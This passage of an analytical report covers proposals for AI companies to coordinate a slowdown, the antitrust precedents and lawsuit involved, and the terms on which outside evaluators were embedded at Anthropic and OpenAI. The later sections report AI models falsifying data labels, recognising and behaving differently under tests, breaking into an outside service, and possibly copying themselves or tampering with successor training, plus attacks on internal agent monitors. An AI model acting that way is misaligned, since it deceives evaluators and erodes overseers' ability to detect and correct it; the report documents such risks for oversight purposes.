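5(1 − r) − 20r = 5 − 25r.

This is less than 3 when r is above 8%. A company that puts the risk at 10% would rather restrain itself if it could be sure the others would too. A company that puts it at 2% would still prefer to race, and for anyone who thinks the danger is a hoax, r is zero. Landemore and Tang may therefore be right about Amodei and wrong about Zuckerberg or Trump. A convenor can reassure the first kind of company with good verification. The second kind of party also needs a sanction, or evidence that the risk is higher than it thinks.

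### Would a few companies write the rules?

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepts that AI needs safeguards but objects to a few large American companies designing them. Amodei had asked for government permission to coordinate. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's essay, Gomez called the companies' plan a cartel and said that nobody should write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver".

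He gave two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved three firms to rate bonds for its capital rules, without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. According to Gomez, there were still only three 25 years later. Bond sellers paid for the ratings, and the firms later gave their highest grade to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985 European car makers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that modern cars were so complex that the makers should control who sold and serviced them.

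Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, doubts that the industry should regulate itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and had not delayed its stock market listing. He argues that Amodei has consistently favoured rules that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as making rivals adopt tests it already uses. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the law requires it, and Karpf expects that without the same legal pressure, AI companies will capture the evaluators they fund.

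Amodei called on governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, and he acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. In June Altman had told the leaders of the G7 countries, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." These statements answer the charge that the companies want no government involvement, but they do not fully answer Karpf, because a company that drafts a rule can still benefit from it after a government makes it law.

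The type of rule also matters. A limit on how fast the leading companies may advance would restrain them and give Cohere time to catch up. A costly safety test required of every developer would favour the largest companies, which could afford it most easily. Gomez's precedents are a strong argument against a closed list of approved evaluators and letting the leaders decide who may compete. They are less relevant to a speed limit, although even that could suit the leaders if it spared them the expense of racing each other.

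Gomez runs a smaller competitor, so he has his own interest here. But the case for his main demand, that others should have a say, does not depend on his motives. The Bangladesh Accord met a similar demand by giving unions as many votes as brands.

### Who could convene a deal?

In April, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei could not simply talk and agree, since all four said that AI was a huge risk. The events of September suggest that they could at least have agreed on a direction. But they would still have needed Zuckerberg and the Chinese developers to join, and four competitors meeting in private to limit their output is close to what competition law forbids.

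Several people have proposed an outside body instead. At the G7 summit in June, Hassabis called for a standards body led by the United States and working closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the proposal, provided that governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. Google and Meta are among the Brookings Institution's donors. The paper's model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering and which can blacklist countries that ignore its standards. Such a body would largely meet Gomez's objection, but if it were led by the United States, it could hardly be neutral between American and Chinese developers.

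Alaga and Schuett had suggested a more modest arrangement as one version of their pausing scheme. Several developers would hire the same auditor and agree to all pause if any of their models failed the auditor's tests. The auditor could keep each company's secrets from the others and announce only the result. Someone would still have to persuade the companies to sign. If they jointly paid the auditor, it would be neutral between them but not independent of them.

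Other proposals start from the need to include China. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends a UN General Assembly process on verification. It also recommends that a body with legitimacy beyond one coalition certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. The United Nations is a more plausible neutral host than Washington, but its process could easily be too slow for a technology that Amodei expected to become much more dangerous within a year. Members of the Kimberley Process have argued about a definition for more than fifteen years.

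Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. They argue that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. An assembly would have a better claim to speak for the public than any company. It is less clear why Beijing or Washington would accept its decisions, and Tang's post in the Taiwanese government would probably not make Beijing more willing to do so.

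By early December 2026 the main developers had not accepted any neutral convenor for an agreement on the pace of AI development. American companies had signed voluntary commitments with the White House on 29 September, two weeks after Trump called their fears a hoax. The White House had the power to get these companies to attend talks, and in June it had used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks. But it was not neutral, because Trump wanted the United States to win the AI race, and the Chinese developers were not involved.

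## What competition law allows rivals and their convenors to do

A neutral convenor might have brought the leaders of the AI companies together, but it could not have made their agreement legal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Prosecutors can seek prison sentences for executives who break it, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

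The offence lies in the agreement, so a company can slow down on its own for any reason. But it is not always clear whether a company is acting alone. OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that gets close to building AI able to outperform people at most valuable work. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but could hardly assist a rival unless the rival agreed. With that agreement, the promise might become an unlawful deal to restrict output.

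American courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal in themselves ("per se"), including fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output. A plaintiff only has to prove that such an agreement existed, and the court does not consider the reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
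2. The defendants show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved that benefit with less harm to competition.

A court could strike down an agreement to slow AI development without examining its effect on competition if it treated the agreement as a limit on output. Under the rule of reason, the court would consider that effect before ruling.

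### Go-betweens and standards bodies

Competitors can form an illegal agreement without speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager in Texas wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight on each letter, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had conspired, because each went along with the invitation knowing that the others had received it too.

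In Europe, the Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand did much of what a convenor and verifier would do for AI developers. It organised meetings for makers of chemicals used in plastics, collected their sales figures and offered to mediate their disputes, though it sold none of the chemicals itself. The European Commission fined it €348,000 for its part in the cartel, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2015. In an earlier cartel, the firm had also calculated how far each member deviated from its agreed market share. AC-Treuhand may well have been neutral between its clients, but that was no defence for helping them break the law.

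A nonprofit can also be liable for what volunteers do in its name. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes safety codes for boilers, which many states and cities have written into law. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, and Hydrolevel had begun selling a rival device with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive sat on the responsible ASME subcommittee, and he and its chairman helped draft a question to the society about such delays. The chairman then wrote the answer, which ASME's staff sent out on the society's letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed customers the letter, which implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.

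ASME had not approved this or gained anything from it, but in *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) the Supreme Court held the society liable, by six votes to three, because the men had acted with its apparent authority. The majority reasoned that the society was well placed to prevent such abuse and that the threat of damages would give it a reason to do so. A body that writes safety rules for AI would have the same reason to keep a developer's employees from deciding whether a rival's model is safe.

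*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a meeting packed with one side's recruits, much like the one Resnick imagined at the IETF. The National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube alone signed up 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and employees who did not work with electrical products.

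The company argued that it had been trying to influence the governments that adopt the code. Competitors can generally lobby a government together without breaking antitrust law, even if they want a rule that hurts their rivals. The Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to the vote, because the association was a private body whose voters included people with a financial interest in the result. Private standards bodies can still set safety rules, but they need procedures that prevent a commercial faction from taking over.

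### Carmakers who slowed down together

American and German carmakers provide the two closest precedents for rivals slowing down a technology. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had conspired to prevent competition over devices that reduce air pollution from cars. The companies shared their patents free of charge, and the government said they had also agreed that none would install a device before the others.

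Events in California made the accusation plausible. Early in 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. That summer the state approved four devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers soon found they could have their own ready for the 1966 models.

The case never went to trial. In October 1969 a court approved a settlement (a consent decree) in which the companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. They had to license their existing patents on the devices free of charge and stop exchanging confidential information about pollution controls. The decree also restricted joint statements to regulators about emissions standards, although companies can normally lobby together. Presumably the government wanted each company to tell regulators separately what it could build, so that if one answered honestly, regulators could see that the others had not.

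The European case concerned a smaller improvement but led to much larger penalties. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, and a bigger tank lets them use more of it between refills. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed this technology at regular meetings of their engineers. They agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, and assured each other that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required.

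In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for agreeing with Daimler on how well to clean exhaust. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel purely for restricting technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%. It accepted that the companies' engineers could lawfully agree on a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks and develop dosing software together.

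In a third episode, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached an understanding with California in July 2019 to meet stricter emissions limits than the Trump administration planned to require. Although the companies had negotiated with a regulator, the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry within weeks. They spent months answering investigators before the department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action.

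### Delaying a risky product

| | American carmakers, as alleged | German carmakers | A proposed AI speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the companies delay | Pollution controls | Better exhaust cleaning | More capable AI |
| Who bears the cost of delay | Everyone who breathes the air | The same people, and buyers who want cleaner cars | Customers and others who would benefit from better AI |
| Who gains | The carmakers | The carmakers | People at risk from AI, and perhaps the leading developers |

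The carmakers delayed a product that would have made other people safer, while Amodei wants to delay one that may endanger them. This difference is large morally but matters much less in American law, because a court that sees a limit on output may never consider the limit's purpose.

The Supreme Court has been unsympathetic to arguments that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead infers that judges are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry. But AI developers could point out that most of the people at risk are not their customers,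 so competition does not protect those people.

Lower courts have occasionally been more lenient. When chiropractors sued the American Medical Association for telling doctors not to work with them, a federal appeals court ruled in 1983 that the association could argue it was protecting patients, provided it showed that its concern was sincere and reasonable and that nothing less restrictive would have been enough. The association still lost at the retrial, partly because it could have tried to educate the public instead of organising a boycott.

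Suppose AI companies agree to a pause that costs their customers $1 billion in delayed improvements and lowers the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. If the accident would do $500 billion of damage, mostly to people who are not customers, the pause prevents an expected $5 billion of harm. Most people would think the pause worthwhile. A court taking the usual approach, the rule of reason, would count the $1 billion as harm to competition but might give the companies no credit for the $5 billion, because preventing harm to outsiders does not make the market more competitive.

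The design of the pause also affects the legal risk. Felstead considers three versions of the pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal contract to stop work carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. Under *Interstate Circuit*, separate contracts would offer little protection if every developer knew that the others were signing the same terms.

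The features that make a pause credible also make it easier to prosecute. Rivals need clear commitments, notice of failed tests, verification and a penalty for cheating, and a plaintiff could use each as evidence that an agreement existed. An embedded evaluator's reports might serve both as proof of good behaviour and as exhibits in court.

### What rivals can do lawfully

Many forms of cooperation on safety are much less risky. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety work, and common standards. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain that limit, but both companies also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival.

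Congress and the Justice Department offer several kinds of protection for such work.

| Tool | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan | Customers and states can still sue, and the department can change its mind |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts must use the rule of reason for joint research, and ventures that notify the government face single rather than triple damages | Agreements to restrict output do not qualify |
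| A 2004 extension of that act | Similar protection for standards bodies | It does not cover the companies that take part |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats | It may not cover other dangers from AI |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence in federal and state antitrust cases | The government must sponsor the agreement for national defence |

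The Justice Department can issue business review letters quickly in an emergency. In July 2020 it told six drug companies that it did not intend to challenge their plan to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments for Covid-19. The companies had promised not to exchange information about prices. A similar letter could cover tests for dangerous AI capabilities, but the department would find it much harder to approve a plan to delay products.

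The Defense Production Act comes closest to the waiver that Amodei wanted. The government used it in August 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Before such an agreement can take effect, the attorney general has to find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. Officials also have to oversee the meetings and keep records. The law might cover a pause in AI development if the president considered it necessary for national defence, but nobody appears to have tested it for a similar purpose.

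A convenor without special protection can still lower the risk by running the talks carefully. It can circulate a written agenda in advance, keep minutes, and have a competition lawyer attend every session to stop any discussion of prices, customers, release dates or planned spending on computing power. None of this makes an illegal agreement legal, and minutes will not help if the participants make a deal outside the sessions. But these steps keep innocent conversations from drifting into these subjects, and give the companies evidence if someone later accuses them of conspiracy.

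Rivals need to take more care when they share data. For many years American regulators accepted surveys of competitors' prices and costs in health care if an outsider ran the survey, the data were more than three months old and each figure combined data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25%. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, but its logic still makes sense. For example, if an outsider publishes the total computing power that two developers use, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's.

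Those conditions make a verifier's job difficult. A deal may include fewer than five frontier developers, one of them could easily account for more than a quarter of the total, and three-month-old data would reveal cheating too late in a fast race. A verifier could avoid these difficulties by announcing only whether each developer had stayed within its limit, but this would not solve the legal problem if the limit itself was unlawful.

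Publishing the results can also help, as the SNP Consortium's members recognised when they gave away their map. An AI safety test that any company can use is easier to defend than one its sponsors keep to themselves.

### Europe after 2004

European law has left more room to weigh public benefits against lost competition. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts them if they promote technical or economic progress and meet three other conditions. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction must be indispensable, and substantial competition must remain.

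The Commission used to grant individual exemptions on these grounds. In 1999 it approved an agreement under which washing machine makers with more than 90% of European sales would stop making or importing their least efficient models. The agreement reduced consumers' choice and removed some of the cheapest machines. But the Commission estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying a better machine. The case is a useful precedent for AI because rivals agreed to withdraw a legal product that harmed other people.

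Since 1 May 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions, instead of notifying the Commission of an agreement to get an exemption. They can still ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question. If they get it wrong, they can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Some kinds of cooperation are still exempt automatically. The exemption for joint research generally requires competitors to have a combined market share of no more than 25%, which the leading AI developers might exceed, and it does not cover agreements to limit output.

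EU regulators would be more likely than an American court to consider the case for a pause. Its sponsors would still have to show that the pause was indispensable and that it brought enough benefit to the users who would wait longer for better models. Showing that benefit is easier if those users share the danger. The washing machine makers had an easier case to make because buyers saved on electricity and anyone could measure the savings, whereas the risk from a future AI model is much harder to measure.

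### Buist v. Anthropic

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between AI companies "or at least enable[d]" them. He said the government would not have to take part but would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but replied that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation".

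On 18 September four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and they ask for triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement. Meta, whose chief executive had opposed a coordinated slowdown, is not a defendant.

The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he knew the plan was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows OpenAI went ahead anyway. Unfortunately, using the waiver request as evidence gives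 companies a reason not to ask in public whether a safety plan is legal.

Their best evidence is probably OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind rather than the replies. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with the other two for several weeks. If those talks included promises about how fast each company would develop AI, they would matter much more than Musk writing "Dario is right", but they could be lawful if they were only about testing. Stan found no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the complaint.

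The Supreme Court requires a complaint to contain facts that suggest companies agreed to act alike, rather than doing so independently. A person can agree with an essay without promising to follow it, and Altman's one firm commitment, to admit evaluators, did not depend on anyone else making the same commitment. But public statements can still lead to enforcement. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, an advertising company whose chief executive had used a call with investors to invite a rival to end a price war.

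The plaintiffs also have an unusual theory of harm. Levine (2026) explains in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that they object to paying the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. If 10 million subscribers each lost the equivalent of $2 a month for a year, damages would be $240 million, or $720 million after trebling, and any one defendant could have to pay the whole amount. But the plaintiffs concede that the slowdown had not yet affected any product when they sued, and it will be hard to prove how good a model would have been without the alleged deal.

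The plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down alone and object only to "collective restraint", according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). These positions closely follow the law, but they leave the companies with the collective action problem that the companies were trying to solve.

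By 3 October all four companies had received the complaint but none had responded. Their responses were due in mid-October, and the court scheduled its first case conference for 23 December. No judge appears to have ruled on any of the claims by early December.

### Would a waiver help?

The president or an agency could not waive the Sherman Act on their own authority. In 1940, oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known about the programme and encouraged it. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that officials could not grant immunity without authority from Congress. An informal waiver might therefore protect AI companies from the agency that issued it but leave them open to suits like Buist.

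Felstead wants Congress to create a narrow exception. It could amend the joint research law to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, provided that the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. It could also create an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on the cybersecurity law. Either change would address a gap, but someone would still have to decide when a risk was serious enough to qualify. If the developers decided, they could call almost any convenient delay a safety measure.

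In the meantime, he suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC replace the general guidelines on competitor collaborations that they withdrew in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against withdrawing them, later became the FTC's chair. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and several commenters had asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* also asked the agencies to clarify what they would allow. New guidelines would reassure company lawyers about joint testing and shared warnings, but they would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

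Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, object to an exemption partly because of motive, calling the companies' request a "ruse". They argue that safety talks can go ahead under a suitable structure until Washington has better leadership. Motive is hard to prove, and Amodei asked only for a waiver covering some conversations. But Hanley and Rao are right that talks do not have to wait, since members of the Frontier Model Forum were already exchanging warnings under an agreement their lawyers had helped design.

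New guidance from the agencies is probably enough for talks, testing and shared warnings. It is not enough for a binding limit on the pace of development, because customers could still sue. The safest way to set such a limit is for the companies to jointly ask Congress for a law that makes developers stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but also the least likely in the near term. The law would also bind Meta, and elected politicians, rather than the companies' lawyers, would decide how much progress to give up.

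## Outside evaluators inside AI companies and the White House accord

A law that required developers to stop at a danger threshold would need someone to check whether their models had reached it. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed up several evaluators, on quite different terms. By then, they and four other companies had also agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors.

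### Why a test before release is not enough

Until recently, outside evaluators usually got a nearly finished model for a few days before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier OpenAI model. But in 41 to 51% of samples, Astra remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

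A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at a rate t in the rest. The tester then measures

m = (1 − a)t, so t = m/(1 − a).

If Astra recognised half of its tests, a measured rate of 0.17% means a true rate of 0.34%, which is still very low. If it recognised 99% of them, the true rate is 17%. A model may recognise a test without writing that down, so the tester cannot directly observe what share of the tests Astra recognised. The same measurement is therefore consistent with both a fairly trustworthy model and a very untrustworthy one.

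Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two further reasons to start earlier. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might make unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers or tamper with the training of its successor. Much also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo points out that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were much earlier in development than a final test would have covered.

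Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument. But the argument has independent support from the work of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from OpenAI, where the attackers were one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The attackers could not have found these weaknesses by testing a released model.

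An embedded evaluator can examine a company's behavior as well as its model's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and use it, and talk to employees directly. They can then check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments and look for problems its staff have missed.

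### METR, SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. METR had six people at the company, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Akinai Kanehiro's Japanese-language report *Anthropic Gives Six People from METR Employee-Level Internal Access* (2026) adds that they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's conclusions but kept the power to remove certain sensitive details, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

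METR was already using that kind of access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the study between 12 August and 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

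METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside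 scientist with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

Even so, METR's access let it see that Anthropic was less sure of one claim in private than in public, which no outsider could have found. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

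METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Amodei had conceded in September that Anthropic chose what to include in its reports and what to leave out. METR's review shows why that matters, because the public statement, though not false, left out how close the company was to the threshold.

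Anthropic also named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic was in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Accenture is a more doubtful choice than METR. Its AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and that Accenture is already the biggest corporate user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Yet under Anthropic's own criteria, an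 evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally.

In Accenture's defence, it is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, whereas a small evaluator that depended on Anthropic's fees might not be. Anthropic also acknowledged that money from a common pool or from governments would be better, but said that neither source existed yet. Donors cannot easily fill the gap. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a nonprofit, but Anthropic alone expects to invest about fourteen times as much through the Accenture partnership.

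### Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo Research is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine efforts to align or control them or their successors. It will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether a monitor could detect it in a model's written reasoning. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised selected models and versions saved during training, and relevant training data, test results and records of behaviour that its monitors have flagged. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

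METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). It can choose what to look for within the agreed limits. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to let METR test its monitoring again.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is not desperate to please OpenAI, but its role is closer to a supplier's than to a verifier's.

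Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the fullest account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks.

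The table sets these terms beside those of METR's study at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 2.5 full-time equivalents for the first study | Six | Chosen by Transluce, approved by OpenAI |
| Duration | Just over eleven weeks for the first study | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal data, staff interviews and the private risk report | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
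| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | That redactions took place, and whether they affected the findings | How redactions affect the conclusions | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

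Two restrictions at OpenAI go further than ordinary redaction. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though its staff will have access to at least one.

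The second restriction removes much of the public benefit of embedding evaluators, because part of the reason to embed them is that some dangers arise before release. The complete report will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. INPO's president also went to the company's board when he lost patience with the managers at Peach Bottom. But the regulator had already closed that plant, and OpenAI's committee will have no regulator to support it.

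### Does the pilot keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows the AI companies closely, is pleased that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. But he concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's 12 September commitment to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. He worries that OpenAI is retreating to a weaker promise, because it presented the pilot as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's commitment.

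OpenAI says each evaluator gets what its assessment requires, including some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible. It calls these agreements a first phase. Transluce expects a fuller assessment, with deeper access, in early 2027.

Mowshowitz is right about the gap. Transluce, one of the evaluators, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. There is a reasonable case for starting small, since OpenAI has to work out how to let outsiders into sensitive systems, and an evaluator that holds a company's secrets is a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But these reasons explain a delay better than they explain letting OpenAI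 decide, request by request, what its evaluators may see.

On 4 December Apollo Research complained that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo could say this publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions of its work. That right is useful even when it does not lead to more access, because without it readers might mistake an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

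Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose AI arm is SpaceXAI, do not appear to have gone even this far by early December, although Musk and Hassabis both endorsed embedded evaluators in September. Google and Meta have let Apollo test new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. The Argon result had the same weakness as the test of Astra. Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models but mentioned being tested more often, and its written reasoning once included a greeting to the evaluators.

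### Five conditions for a credible evaluator

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations published minimum terms for this kind of work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for the following:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the company. No AI company should own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and their pay should not depend on what they find.
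2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
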